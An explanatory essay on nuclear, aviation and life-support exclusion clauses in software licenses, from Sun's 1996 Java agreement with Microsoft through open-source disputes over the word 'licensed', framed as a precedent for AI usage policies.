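# High-risk use exclusions in software licenses and what they suggest for AI usage policies

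## Where nuclear, aviation and life-support clauses in software licenses came from

A high-risk use clause in a software license excludes uses in which a software failure could kill or injure people or cause severe damage. The usual examples are nuclear plants, aircraft control and life-support machines. Software companies have used such clauses since the 1990s in licenses for programming languages, operating systems and even programs with no apparent connection to these uses. Companies that provide artificial intelligence (AI) now publish rules about dangerous uses. The older clauses are a precedent for those rules because they tried to keep a general-purpose product out of dangerous settings through a contract.

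Sun Microsystems, the computer maker that created the Java programming language, licensed Java to Microsoft on March 11, 1996. Section 10.2 of their *Technology License and Distribution Agreement* (1996), titled "High Risk Activities", is a full example of a high-risk use exclusion. Many later licenses repeat the section almost word for word.

### The clause, phrase by phrase

The section first states that Java "is not fault-tolerant", which means that Sun did not build it to keep working when part of it fails. It then states that Sun did not design, manufacture or intend Java for "on-line control equipment in hazardous environments requiring fail-safe performance". On-line control equipment steers a process as it runs, and a fail-safe system goes into a harmless state when it breaks, as a railway signal does by turning red. The clause therefore covers the software that moves a nuclear plant's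 control rods but not the plant's payroll program.

The clause then lists dangerous settings: nuclear facilities, aircraft navigation or communication systems, air traffic control, direct life support machines and weapons systems. The words "such as" introduce the list, so these are examples of a broader category, settings in which failure "could lead directly to death, personal injury, or severe physical or environmental damage". "Could" means that the possibility of harm is enough, but "directly" narrows the test. If an engineer orders the wrong valve because of a faulty spreadsheet, and the valve bursts a year later, the spreadsheet arguably falls outside the test.

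The verbs in the clause have different legal effects. The opening statement that Java "is not designed" for high-risk activities only describes the product. In the next sentence, Sun "disclaims" any warranty that Java is fit for those activities. Microsoft then promises that it "will not knowingly use, distribute or resell" Java, or products containing it, for them. Microsoft also agrees to give its customers and end users a copy of the notice, but the notice consists of the opening sentence alone, so it includes neither Sun's disclaimer nor Microsoft's promise.

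The contract also contains the same clause with the roles reversed. Microsoft was to write its own version of Java for Windows and license it back to Sun, and for that software Microsoft makes the disclaimer and Sun makes the promise. If Sun later permitted more high-risk activities under its standard terms, it had to notify Microsoft, and Microsoft's rights would change automatically.

### The legal terms

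A license is permission to do something that the owner of a work could otherwise forbid, such as copying or running a program. A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. Most commercial software licenses are both, so one document can grant permission and hold the user to promises.

In a warranty disclaimer, the seller declines to promise that the product is fit for a use, but does not forbid that use. Section 6.3 of the 1996 contract already disclaimed every warranty not set out in the agreement, including fitness for any particular purpose, so the special disclaimer for high-risk activities mostly repeated it. Section 10.2 added Microsoft's promise not to use the product for those activities, which lawyers call a covenant, and the duty to pass on the warning. A license can also exclude a use from what it permits, through what lawyers call a condition or scope limit, and that use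 may then infringe copyright.

An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses or legal claims. Under the Java license between Sun Microsystems and Microsoft, Microsoft had to defend Sun and cover its costs if someone brought a product liability claim (a claim that a defective product caused harm) over a Microsoft product containing Java. Sun's indemnity to Microsoft was capped at $17.5 million, the sum of five yearly license fees of $3.5 million. Microsoft's indemnity to Sun had the same cap for most claims but no cap for product liability.

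A usage policy, or acceptable use policy, is an AI provider's set of rules on permitted and forbidden uses. Cloud and AI companies have their own versions of the high-risk clause, some in these policies and some in the accompanying contracts.

### From Java to Windows

Sun's licenses of 1995 had a general warranty disclaimer but no high-risk clause. Sun Microsystems' *Version 1.0 Alpha2* (1995), the license for a test release of Java and the HotJava web browser, allowed academic, research and internal business use, and required anyone planning a commercial product to negotiate with Sun. Sun Microsystems' *HotJava Version pre-Beta1* (1995) allowed only demonstration and internal evaluation.

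By March 1996 Sun was licensing Java for use inside other companies' products, and the license included the clause. The timing suggests that Sun wanted the warning once it could no longer track where its software was used, though no Sun document gives that as the reason. Java's design would have made tracking harder. Meeker (2021) explains in *A Brief History of Java Licensing* that a Java program runs on any computer that has a "virtual machine", a layer of software between the program and the operating system. A program written for an office computer could end up running somewhere quite different.

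Later that year Sun put a shorter clause into the license for its free developer's kit. Sun Microsystems' *Java Developer's Kit Version 1.0.2 Binary Code License* (1996), marked 9-6-96, covers the on-line control of aircraft, air traffic, and aircraft navigation and communications, as well as the "design, construction, operation or maintenance of any nuclear facility". It omits life support, weapons and the test of harm. But the nuclear part is wider than in the Microsoft contract, because it doesn't require that the software control anything. Read literally, it covers a drawing program that an architect uses to design the plant's canteen. The clause also binds everyone who downloads the kit, since the licensee "warrants that it will not use or redistribute the Software for such purposes".

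This wording was still in force in February 1998, when Hermann (1998) quoted it "for the record", without further comment, from the license for the next version of the kit. The post, *Java's capabilities*, appeared in a discussion group for Ada, a rival programming language with users in aviation.

Microsoft meanwhile passed the notice on, as its 1996 contract with Sun required. An undated supplemental license from Microsoft for Windows components reproduces Sun's sentence under the heading "Note on Java Support", followed by the statement "Sun Microsystems, Inc. has contractually obligated Microsoft to make this disclaimer." In August 1998, *Lab Notes* (1998) in GCN, a trade paper on government computing, reported the Java warning in the licenses for both Windows 98 and the Internet Explorer 4.0 browser. GCN did not mention the statement about Sun, so it is less certain when Microsoft began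 to include it. Microsoft did not always do so. Its license for a kit for writing device drivers has the notice in capital letters, followed directly by the warranties.

Readers at the time found the warning funny. Tech Monitor noticed it in the Windows 95 license and hoped it was a ploy by Microsoft to give people "the Java jitters". Microsoft had a plausible motive, because Java was a competitor's technology, but it was Sun that had required the notice. GCN jokingly suggested a license warning against using Windows NT aboard missile cruisers too, a reference to the troubles of the USS Yorktown, a Navy missile cruiser that ran Windows NT. In Microsoft's supplemental license, the warning applies only to Java, although Java was one component of a much larger system that could also fail. The warning's presence reflected contracts between companies and gave little information about which component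 was more dangerous.

The same Microsoft license also has a nuclear clause in its export paragraph, which forbids passing the software to anyone who the user knows, or has reason to know, will use it to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This is a purpose-based exclusion because it depends on what someone is trying to do with the software. The Java notice is a failure-based exclusion, which concerns harm from the product breaking down or erring in a dangerous setting. The export paragraph would cover a weapons designer even if the software worked perfectly, whereas the Java notice would not. AI usage policies contain both kinds of exclusion, and how failure-based exclusions fared is weaker evidence about purpose-based ones.

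Sun kept shortening its clause. The Java license quoted in the programmer Josef Sipek's blog post *Licenses can be amusing* mentions nuclear facilities but no longer aircraft. Sipek took this clause for an attempt to cover every possible "mega-misuse". The user acknowledges that the software is not designed or intended for use in a nuclear facility but makes no promise, and Sun disclaims any warranty of fitness for that use. A similar sentence appears in Sun's *OpenSPARC T2 Binary Software License Agreements*, a set of licenses for tools that accompanied one of its processor designs. It says the software is "not designed, licensed or intended" for nuclear use, and the added word "licensed" later led to a dispute about whether the sentence limits permission.

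The same set includes a license for Solaris Express, a test version of Sun's operating system. In it, the user acknowledges that the software may contain errors and is not meant for nuclear facilities "or any other safety critical systems". Sun was using a narrow clause and an open-ended one at the same time. It never explained the difference, which may only mean that two lawyers worked from different templates.

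### The chip makers' life support policies

Chip makers had been writing similar clauses for more than a decade. National Semiconductor's *1983 National NS16000 Databook* (1983), a technical catalogue for engineers, includes a "Life Support Policy" in its front pages. Under this policy, the company's chips are not authorized for "critical components" of life support equipment unless the company's president has agreed in writing. The policy appears again in the company's *1984 National MOS Memory Databook* (1984).

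A fuller, undated copy, National Semiconductor's *Life Support Policy*, also requires the general counsel's approval. It defines a life support device as one that surgeons implant in the body, or one that supports or sustains life and whose failure, in proper use, "can be reasonably expected to result in a significant injury to the user". A critical component is one whose failure can reasonably be expected to make the whole device fail or to affect its safety. This test is stricter than Sun's "could lead directly to" because the result must be reasonably expected, not merely possible. A maker of pacemakers could write to National Semiconductor's president to request approval, whereas Sun's developer license offered no procedure for obtaining it.

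By 2001 the practice was widespread. *Life Support* (2001), an engineer's column in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, told readers to expect such a paragraph in the first few pages of every semiconductor data book. The practice continues today. For example, the chip maker onsemi states that its products are "not designed, intended, or authorized" for use as critical components in life support systems, or for the class of medical devices that US regulators treat as riskiest.

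The idea for the software clause likely came from the chip clause, but the source of its wording is undocumented. National Semiconductor's policy is thirteen years older than the Sun–Microsoft contract. Sun built workstations, so its engineers must have handled chip makers' data books, and its lawyers could easily have seen the policy there. A Texas Instruments notice defines "Critical Applications" as those with potential risks of "death, personal injury, or severe property or environmental damage", which differs from Sun's test of harm by one word. But the notice is undated, so Texas Instruments may have borrowed the wording from a software contract, or both companies may have taken it from a third contract. National Semiconductor's policy is dated but covers only medical equipment. It is unknown where the references to reactors and aircraft came from, or whether Sun's lawyers drafted the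 sentence or found it in an older agreement.

### Why companies wrote it, and how it spread

The best evidence on motive comes from suppliers of parts and materials for medical implants. It is only an analogy to software, but it dates from just before Sun's clause. *Medical Devices, Component Materials, and Product Liability* (Citron, 1994) describes why these suppliers were afraid. Injured patients' lawyers looked for a defendant with money, so a company that sold a few dollars' worth of raw material could face hundreds of lawsuits over a device it had neither designed nor made. Suppliers usually won, but their legal fees could still reach millions of dollars, far more than the business was worth. Some established makers of integrated circuits had refused to supply chips for implants.

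Citron also explained why an indemnity did not fully protect a supplier. Even if the device maker agreed to bear the loss, the plaintiff could still sue the supplier, who then had to hand over documents and put up with the publicity. And an indemnity from a small start-up is worth little if the company cannot pay. A use exclusion, if customers heed it, prevents the accident and therefore the lawsuit, which helps explain why a supplier might want one on top of an indemnity, as Sun had from Microsoft.

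Citron wrote from the device makers' side and was arguing for a law to shield suppliers, so the account may overstate the danger. It also doesn't cover any software companies. A fiber sewn into a heart valve is physically present in the patient, and a court can trace it to the firm that spun it. Software had been the subject of far fewer injury suits by 1996. The suppliers' reasoning still applies to software, because a supplier earns little from any one dangerous use and could lose a great deal. The *Dr. Dobb's* column attributed the same reasoning to chip makers. In its parody of the life support paragraph, the manufacturer does not want to hear from the customer, the customer's lawyer, or the lawyer for a customer's customer who has died. The closest thing to direct evidence about Sun is the uncapped indemnity for product liability, which shows that its negotiators had injury claims in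 mind.

A second motive, evident from the clause's wording, was to warn users about the software's limits. Sun stated that Java was not fault-tolerant and, in the Solaris Express license, that the software might contain errors. There is no reason to doubt either statement. Flight control software goes through testing that nobody pays for in a free developer's kit, and a company that has not done that testing has an honest reason to warn people against such uses. The two motives support each other, since a true warning is also more useful in court.

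For many later companies, though, copying explains the clause better than either motive does. Law Insider's *Common use of High Risk Activities Clause in Contracts*, a page from a database of contract texts, lists 29 contracts with a single version of the clause and dozens more with small changes. That version is the 1996 text with "Software" in place of "Technology". It keeps the statement that the product is not "manufactured" for use as control equipment, an odd verb for a program that customers download. A match this long, including the odd verb, cannot be coincidence, but the database does not show who copied from whom.

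The clause spread to licenses for software unrelated to nuclear reactors. Syncro, whose name appears in the most common version, sells tools for editing structured documents and turning them into PDF files. Caphyon used the clause for Advanced Installer, a program that packages other programs for installation. VERBI makes software that social scientists use to sort interview transcripts. None of these products could run an air traffic control system. The clause's presence in such licenses is therefore poor evidence that the supplier had thought about dangerous uses of its own product.

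Individuals also copied Sun's wording. A short *License Agreement* on a personal website uses Sun's aircraft and nuclear language, with "Licensor" in place of Sun's name, and refers to the licensor as "he" in the liability section. Users of this hobbyist's program must not knowingly use it for a nuclear facility and must ensure that later users get a copy of the notice.

The copies came to differ in the part that matters most to a court, which is whether the clause contains a promise. Syncro's version describes the software and disclaims the warranty, but drops the promise that Microsoft made to Sun. Other companies in the same collection put a promise back in, and CloudBolt, a maker of cloud management software, did not prohibit the use but placed all the risk of it on the customer. Microsoft's Java notice changed in the same way as others reused it. A contract in Law Insider's *Common use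 of NOTE ON JAVA SUPPORT Clause in Contracts* turns the warning into a promise: "You warrant that you will not use the Software for such purposes." Clauses with the same heading and the same list of reactors and aircraft can therefore be a warning in one license and a binding promise in another.

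## Warning, promise or limit on permission: what the wording does

A few verbs determine whether a high-risk use clause forbids anything. A clause can do any of five things, and longer clauses do several at once.

A warning describes the product as not designed or not intended for a dangerous use. It does not prohibit that use, so a plant operator who runs the software in a reactor anyway has not broken the license. Many licenses have the user "acknowledge" the description, which makes it harder to plead ignorance later but does not commit the user to avoiding the use.

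In many legal systems, a sale carries an unwritten promise that the goods are fit for their purpose. A seller can remove that promise with a warranty disclaimer. The operator can still run the software in a reactor, but can't claim that the seller promised it was fit for that use.

A promise not to use the software in a nuclear plant governs the user's conduct, so an operator who breaks it has broken a contract even if the reactor runs perfectly. The promise binds only the people who agreed to it, so it does not bind the plant's neighbors.

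A limit on permission works through copyright rather than contract, so a user can violate it without having promised anything. This matters because a copyright owner generally has stronger remedies than someone suing for breach of contract.

A clause can also allow high-risk use but make the user responsible for either installing safeguards, such as a backup system, or bearing the losses. An indemnity goes furthest because the user also pays for claims that third parties bring against the supplier.

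The table classifies five real clauses by what they mainly do. Sun Microsystems wrote four of them, so company style alone does not explain the differences. The wording of Sun's Java distribution license comes from *dlj 1.1*, a copy kept by Gentoo, which packages the free operating system Linux with thousands of other programs. Two more clauses come from ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of license texts, under the entries *BSD 3-Clause No Nuclear Warranty* and *Sun BSD-Style with Additional Restrictions*.

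| Clause | Key wording | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Sun's BSD-style license, one version | The user acknowledges that the software is "not designed or intended" for nuclear facilities | Warning |
| Sun's Java distribution license | The same, and Sun "disclaims any express or implied warranty of fitness for such uses" | Warning and warranty disclaimer |
| Sun's 1996 Java developer's kit | The licensee "warrants that it will not use or redistribute" the software for aircraft control or nuclear facilities | Promise not to use |
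| Sun's license with a disparagement rule | Sun grants the license "provided that" the licensee does not use the software in a way that disparages Sun | Limit on permission |
| CloudBolt's high-risk clause | The customer carries all the risk of high-risk use | Responsibility for losses |

"Warrants" in the developer's kit can mislead because it usually signals a seller's assurance about a product. Here the user gives the assurance, about their own behavior. The disparagement rule has nothing to do with danger, but the table includes it because "provided that" clearly makes it a limit on permission. The permission depends on the licensee's compliance.

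### The word "licensed"

One sentence in Sun's variant of the BSD license is much harder to classify. The original license, from the University of California, Berkeley, lets anyone use, change and redistribute a program as long as they keep its notices. Sun added a sentence about nuclear facilities and called the result BSD+. In the version that SPDX, a standard catalogue of licenses, lists as the *BSD 3-Clause No Nuclear License*, the user acknowledges that the software is "not designed, licensed or intended" for use in designing, building, running or maintaining a nuclear facility. "Designed" and "intended" describe the product, but "licensed" could mean that Sun doesn't permit these uses, which would turn the warning into a limit on permission.

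Sun planned to release software for displaying text on screen under BSD+. In January 2002, Dmitry Bolkhovityanov, of the Budker Institute of Nuclear Physics in Novosibirsk, asked Sun whether physics laboratories would lose the right to use any Linux distribution that included it. In *Another approach to text in X*, Gelfenbain (2002), a Sun developer, passed on the legal department's answer that the sentence in BSD+ was "a notice and not a restriction per se", and that Sun had meant the license to remain consistent with the Open Source Definition, the best-known test of what counts as open source.

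The matter was still unsettled in May 2003, when Arnaud Vandyck raised the same sentence with Debian, a Linux distribution run by volunteers, because it covered code in ArgoUML, a program for drawing software designs. Debian accepts software into its main collection only if the license meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines, and guideline 6 forbids discrimination against "fields of endeavor", meaning kinds of work. Glenn Maynard thought the sentence failed guideline 6. Henning Makholm first called it "a peculiarly written warranty disclaimer", then noticed the word "licensed" and proposed that Debian not treat the code as free until Sun explained what it meant. Joel Baker also read the sentence as a disclaimer, but one with "stronger teeth" because some jurisdictions don't let a company disclaim all responsibility. He guessed that "licensed" had got in by accident from the standard text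 of Sun's proprietary licenses.

A message that June, *Re: Licence issue (debian in particular)* (2003), suggested another possible reading, in which "licensed" refers to a US regulator's approval of equipment for a nuclear plant. Its author argued that Debian should adopt this reading if the text allowed it.

Debian's contributors were still arguing a decade later, in October 2004, about the license for JavaCC, a tool for programmers. Brian Thomas Sniffen defended the regulatory reading and named the Department of Energy as the licensing body. (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses US civilian reactors, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Topic (2004), in *Re: Is javacc DFSG compliant?*, replied that the license would be much easier to understand if it mentioned a regulator, and that a software license has no need to restate local law. Topic also wondered, half-jokingly, whether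 the sentence would stop anyone from running JavaCC in a secret North Korean reactor. In *Is BSD+ DFSG compliant?* (2004), Topic blamed Sun's legal department for the confusion and noted that Sun had since moved some BSD+ code to less ambiguous terms.

The next dispute, in 2012, concerned Java 3D, Sun's graphics library. *Re: Java3D license incompatible with DFSG?* (2012) quotes Steve Langasek, who called the sentence a standard disclaimer recording that no government agency had approved the software for nuclear use. The message replies that only the license gives anyone permission to copy, so people whom Sun has not licensed have none. It also denies that the sentence is standard, since admittedly limited research had found only Sun's text and other projects' copies of it. In *libjava3d contain is non-free codes*, Bourg (2014) offered better evidence for the regulatory reading by citing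 *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors*, a document on certification criteria in several European countries. People in the nuclear industry evidently do use "licensing" software to mean regulatory approval.

The sentence is probably a notice. Sun's lawyers described it as one, and the layout of the license supports them. The license first permits "redistribution and use" generally, then lists its conditions. The nuclear sentence comes at the end, after the paragraph on liability, and is not among the conditions. A related license, listed in ScanCode LicenseDB as the *Sun No High Risk Activities License*, contains the same sentence, including the word "licensed", and then disclaims any warranty of fitness for nuclear use. A company has little need to disclaim fitness for a use it has not permitted, although cautious lawyers do write both. Courts in many countries also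 interpret an unclear standard form against the company that drafted it.

On the other side, one word has a plain meaning, and it appears in a document whose whole function is to license. The 2002 reassurance was an email summarizing the opinion of unnamed lawyers. A later owner of the copyright might not feel bound by it, and Oracle acquired Sun's software when it bought the company in 2010.

### Two versions, two outcomes

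Sun also published the sentence without the word "licensed". SPDX lists the older version, which includes the word, as BSD-3-Clause-No-Nuclear-License and the version without it as BSD-3-Clause-No-Nuclear-Warranty. SPDX's note says that the older version makes the software "not licensed" for nuclear use, "as opposed to a disclaimer for such use". The word returns in SPDX's *BSD 3-Clause No Nuclear License 2014*, which carries Oracle's copyright notice. Not every cataloguer treats the word as decisive. ScanCode LicenseDB files even the version without it under "Free Restricted", the category it also uses for Sun's disparagement rule.

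Fedora, the Linux distribution sponsored by Red Hat, went through the same disagreement. Cox (2007), in *License review for new itext version*, thought that the sentence forbids nothing and that nuclear users proceed at their own risk. The question came up again in February 2008 over xmlroff, a program for formatting documents. Boyer (2008), in *xmlroff BSD with usage restriction*, read the wording as only an additional "there is no warranty" disclaimer. Callaway (2008), of Red Hat, then called the license "a show stopper" because of the words "not ... licensed ... for use", but added that Sun had seemed willing to fix the wording the last time this happened.

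Fedora's contributors still took the stricter view when Hrončok (2021) asked about a single example file containing the sentence. Florian Weimer thought the drafter had carefully avoided a restriction. Another participant could not tell whether "licensed" referred to copyright or to a regulator. Ben Cotton advised removing the file, and Hrončok agreed and asked the program's authors to consider dropping the sentence.

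Cotton contrasted it with Fedora's "Nuclear Variant" of the MIT license, another short permissive license. The variant repeats Sun's 1996 description almost word for word, from hazardous environments to weapons systems, but omits the word "licensed", and Cotton read it as disclaiming responsibility for the use without forbidding it. In July 2024 Fedora added BSD-3-Clause-No-Nuclear-Warranty to its license data, according to a changelog that Oracle (2024) hosts. Fedora apparently accepts this license, since its entry lacks the "not-allowed" mark that some neighboring entries carry.

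Fedora therefore tolerates a long and alarming list of dangers but removes a file over a much milder sentence. A distribution passes code on to everyone, including nuclear plants, so it needs to be sure of its permission. Deleting one example file is also far easier than going to court to find out what Sun meant.

Trisquel, a distribution that admits only free software, reached the opposite conclusion. In January 2015 it closed a complaint about Java 3D, marking the complaint "wrong". Trisquel's *Java3D license problem (BSD License + additional restriction)* (2014) quotes Langasek's opinion as Debian's conclusion, although it was one contributor's view and another had disputed it.

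### Why a warning passes the Open Source Definition

The rule behind these decisions is also criterion 6 of the Open Source Definition. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that approves licenses as open source, derived the definition from Debian's guidelines. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) bars a license from restricting anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor", with business and genetic research as examples. The stated aim is mainly commercial, to prevent "license traps" that would keep businesses from using open source.

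Whether a clause meets the criterion depends on whether it restricts use. A warning passes because it leaves a reactor operator with the same permission as everyone else. A warranty disclaimer also takes no permission away, and open source licenses routinely disclaim warranties to all users. A limit on permission fails because it excludes one kind of work. A promise not to use the program for that work also fails, because the operator could copy the program but would break the contract by running it.

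It is less clear whether clauses about responsibility restrict use. A term that makes only nuclear users pay the author's legal costs forbids nothing, but it attaches a cost to one field. In *OSD #6 (fields of endeavor) and research vs commercial rights*, part of a debate over the meaning of "restrict", Clark (2004) thought it too narrow to count only terms that "completely preclude" a use. On Clark's broader reading, an indemnity aimed at a single field would probably fail OSD #6.

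The annotations to criterion 5, which protects persons and groups, apply the same distinction to export law. A license may warn users about export restrictions and remind them to obey the law, but it may not make those restrictions part of its own terms.

Some approved licenses contain high-risk acknowledgments. In *testing kit conformance as a condition of distribution* (2004), Mitchell Baker of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked whether a BSD license would be acceptable if it included the nuclear sentence without the word "licensed". Baker had seen the clause in approved licenses from Apple and RealNetworks and, less certainly, in the Reciprocal Public License, and believed it passed because the user only acknowledges something. The Open Source Initiative's website carries Apple's license as *Apple Public Source License 2.0*, and Fedora's *Allowed Licenses* includes both Apple's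 license and RealNetworks'. Reviewers approve a whole license at once, so this shows that the acknowledgment did not prevent approval, but not that anyone studied it closely.

A license's rejection also needs careful interpretation, because the nuclear wording may not be the reason for it. Fedora's *Not-Allowed Licenses* includes the Sun Binary Code License, and the text in Fedora's *License Notes* contains the version of the nuclear sentence that includes "licensed". But that license also forbids users to modify the software, which would rule it out anyway.

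### Does an author need a ban?

Four years before Baker's question, the same mailing list had argued over whether a warning is enough. Wells (2000) asked in *prohibiting use that would result in death or personal injury* whether an open source license could forbid use "where there is any risk of death or personal injury". Wells thought such a ban contradicts criterion 6 but is entirely reasonable. In many jurisdictions an author can't disclaim liability for killing or seriously injuring someone, so the author forbids the dangerous use instead. Wells feared that if the license allowed every use, a victim could argue that the author was negligent in not making the software suitable for every use.

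Wells was right that disclaimers can fail. Dixon (2000), a lawyer, had once got a disclaimer thrown out for a client "fairly easily". Cox's *Licensing and copyright* (2004) made the same point about liability for injury in Britain. Moen (2000) had some hope that judges would notice the economic substance of the situation and that the author had openly refused any warranty. Balling (2000) answered that in some places statute leaves judges no choice. In a later message Balling, an unpaid programmer, refused to depend on a court's goodwill after somebody had used the code to monitor pacemakers.

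A ban does not necessarily work where a disclaimer fails. It might help the author in court as evidence that they neither intended nor expected the use, but a warning is evidence of the same thing. Seth Schoen had proposed a warning on the day the thread began, stating that the software was "not designed or intended" to control running systems on which lives depend, such as those in hospitals, aircraft, and nuclear or chemical plants. Wells adopted it for the time being. Johnson (2000) liked it because it gives notice without forbidding anything. Balling objected that it does not solve Wells's problem where such disclaimers are void. That is true, but a ban has a similar weakness, because the person most likely to sue, such as a pacemaker patient, never agreed to the license and is bound by neither the warning nor the ban.

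Wells's comparison with white-water rafting obscures this difficulty. The rafting company made Wells write out the dangers by hand because it believed nothing less would stand up in court, but Wells was also the person at risk. When an airline accepts a software license, the risk falls on its passengers.

Dixon made the strongest case for a ban. Dixon wrote that an author who does not explicitly forbid life-safety uses can't disclaim all the risk of them, even after disclosing the dangers, and that the health warning on cigarettes had done little to protect tobacco companies. The comparison only partly fits, because tobacco companies sold cigarettes for smoking, the use the warning was about, whereas Schoen's sentence is about a use for which the author does not offer the software. A supplier that knows hospitals run its program on life-support machines, and keeps selling it to them, is closer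 to the tobacco companies. But if that supplier ignored its own ban, the ban would hardly help it more than a warning.

Behlendorf (2000) doubted that Wells's premise applied to software given away free, since courts treat a transaction differently when nobody has paid. Behlendorf suggested looking instead for cases in which readers had successfully sued authors over information in a book. The distinction between free and paid software matters a good deal to volunteers but much less to companies like Sun that collected license fees.

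The objection that a ban breaks the Open Source Definition is correct, because criterion 6 protects fields of endeavor, such as flying aircraft, and has no exception for safety. But the definition only determines which software may carry the open source label, which affects what distributions will ship. It doesn't affect whether a court would uphold the ban, and an author who worries more about the software being used in pacemakers than about losing the label is free to write one.

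Moen also objected on practical grounds that no list of forbidden roles could cover every situation where a defect might cause loss. Wells's wording avoids a list but is far too broad. "Any risk" of injury applies to a hospital's appointment calendar and a delivery firm's route planner, and their users could not tell whether they were complying.

### Failure and purpose

The high-risk clauses discussed so far are failure-based, so they would be unnecessary if software never failed. A purpose-based exclusion would then matter even more, because software without faults would be more useful to someone designing a nerve gas.

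Weapons appear in both kinds of clause. Fedora's Nuclear Variant lists weapons systems next to life-support machines, as settings in which a software failure could lead directly to death, for example by sending a missile off course. An export clause like Microsoft's instead addresses the harm a weapon does when it works as intended.

Readers can easily confuse a warning that software may be unreliable with a restriction on its use. In the comments on *This is why I drink* (2017), an article about Fedora's legal affairs, readers discussed an Apple clause against weapons use. One suggested that Apple wanted to avoid incidents like a reported bug in Microsoft's database software that had threatened the security of Russian nuclear materials. Another connected the clause with US rules against exporting dangerous technology.

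Sun's BSD sentence can cause the same confusion because it has no failure test. It covers the design and construction of nuclear facilities as well as their operation, and it doesn't mention harm. In the 2007 Fedora discussion that Cox joined, one participant assumed the sentence was about nuclear weapons. It derives from Sun's liability clauses, which shows that it is about failure, but readers couldn't tell that from the sentence alone.

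SPDX's *BSD 3-Clause No Military License* is the 2014 Oracle license with "military" in place of "nuclear", a small change that gives the exclusion a different aim. The exclusion covers military laundries as well as missile silos, so it does not depend on how dangerous a malfunction would be. Whoever made the change presumably objected to working for armies. The regulatory reading of "licensed" also makes little sense in this version, because armies have no equivalent of a nuclear regulator that licenses software for their bases.

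A warning suits failure-based exclusions much better than purpose-based ones. Learning that a program is not fault-tolerant gives an engineer a selfish reason to choose another for a reactor, but a weapons designer has no such reason to avoid a program that is not intended for weapons. To have legal force, a purpose-based exclusion must therefore be a promise or a limit on permission, and either form fails criterion 6.

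Even a term that only repeats the law can conflict with Debian's free software guidelines. In 2000 the license for Analog, a program that analyzes website traffic, forbade any action that was illegal under international or local law and made whoever committed it solely responsible. Joey Hess, quoted in *Re: FWD: Analog licence violates DFSG* (2000), considered this a blatant breach of guideline 6. The part about responsibility would have been harmless without the word "forbidden". Because the term included local law, a dissident in a country that outlaws criticism of the government would violate the license as well as the law by using Analog to count visits to a critical website.

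The same objection applies to export control. GNU Taler's *plan nine*, a copy of an essay on the license for the Plan 9 operating system, accepts that US export rules apply in certain situations whether or not a license mentions them. But if a license makes compliance a condition, the rules can also apply to people and activities outside US jurisdiction.

The JSON license, which the programmer Douglas Crockford wrote for software that handles the JSON data format, is purely purpose-based and does not address malfunction. It adds one sentence to the MIT license, saying that the software shall be used "for Good, not Evil". The license doesn't define evil or name anyone to judge it, so a cautious lawyer can't confirm that any product complies. On a Fedora mailing list in December 2022, Weimer gave it as an example of "an obscure field-of-use restriction". Fedora allows neither this license nor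 one that Meta wrote for its Llama AI models, which comes with rules on users' conduct.

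## Whether software companies enforced the clauses

A licensor enforces a high-risk use clause when it acts against an excluded use by suing the user, terminating the license, auditing the customer or refusing to sell. Citing the clause only as a defense after an injured person has sued does not count as enforcement.

Five general web searches found no lawsuit to enforce the clauses. The searches combined phrases from the clauses, such as "High Risk Activities", "fail-safe performance" and "nuclear facility", with words like "lawsuit", "breach" and "enforced", and returned only license texts and suits over other license terms. They did not cover case-law databases or news archives, so such a suit may well exist. Companies could also have enforced the clauses through audits, license terminations or refused sales, which seldom become public.

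Software companies do enforce other terms. Sun sued Microsoft over the same 1996 Java contract that contained the high-risk clause, but the dispute was about whether Microsoft's version of Java stayed compatible with Sun's. In Britain, IBM terminated a license for its mainframe software and sued over reverse engineering in *IBM v LzLabs*. IBM won on most issues and obtained an injunction, according to the law firm Jones Day's *UK Court Rules on Reverse Engineering of Mainframe Software* (2025). The judge, O'Farrell, also examined whether IBM's audit request and its termination of the license were valid. By December 2016 Oracle was pursuing Java customers for fees, according to Slashdot's *Oracle Begins Aggressively Pursuing Java Licensing Fees*, which summarizes an article in The Register. All three companies had revenue or control of a market at stake, whereas a licensor loses neither when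 a nuclear plant runs its free program without incident.

### A Java program in a reactor control room

Suppose an engineer downloads a free Java program and installs it on a monitoring display in a reactor's control room. The program works perfectly, and the display shows temperatures and pressures but can't move a valve or a control rod.

The licensor would first have to learn of the installation. Mondaq's *A Practical Guide to Software License Agreements* explains that vendors can enforce some limits with technology, such as license keys that expire, but depend on customers' honesty and a contractual right to audit for many others. Someone who gives a program away usually has no audit right. Sun Microsystems warned in one license containing the nuclear sentence that the software might collect system data automatically, but such data would not normally reveal that a computer is being used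 in a reactor control room. The licensor would more likely learn this from a support request or a conference talk.

The company would then have to prove a breach, and whether there was one depends on the version of the license. The Java license that Sipek quoted contains no promise for the engineer to break. The 1998 license that Hermann quoted does contain a promise, which covers operating a nuclear facility. A control room display is part of operating the plant, so a breach of that license would be easy to show.

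The wording of Sun's contract with Microsoft would make the case harder. It covers "on-line control equipment" whose failure could lead directly to injury, and the display controls nothing, although operators act on what it shows. The plant's design also matters. At ITER, an international fusion project, the systems that protect people and guard against nuclear accidents act independently of the central control system. In a plant with that layout, the safety systems would keep running if the display froze, and the operator could argue that its failure would not lead directly to harm. AVEVA, which sells industrial software, addresses this problem in its own clause, quoted in Law Insider's *High Risk Use*, by exempting engineering tools and other applications whose failure would not cause death, injury or severe damage.

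Some versions of the clause, such as the one in the hobbyist's *License Agreement*, prohibit only knowing use, so the licensor would also have to prove that the licensee knew about the high-risk use. The engineer plainly knows where the display is, but a distributor that sold the program as part of a larger package might not know where its customers installed it.

### What the licensor could recover

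Even if the licensor proved a breach, it would probably recover little. Contract damages generally compensate for the loss the breach caused, and here nothing has failed. The program was free, so the licensor hasn't lost a fee either. AVEVA would have a stronger claim to damages, because its customers must get written consent before high-risk use and consult it about the deployment and the support plan. It could claim what it would have charged for these. A licensor could also ask a court to order the plant to stop using the program, but it would have to pay lawyers to do this even though the program was causing no trouble.

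Some licenses include an indemnity for breaches. One Sun license in ScanCode LicenseDB makes the user cover Sun's costs when use violates the terms, but this too applies only if a third party sues over that use.

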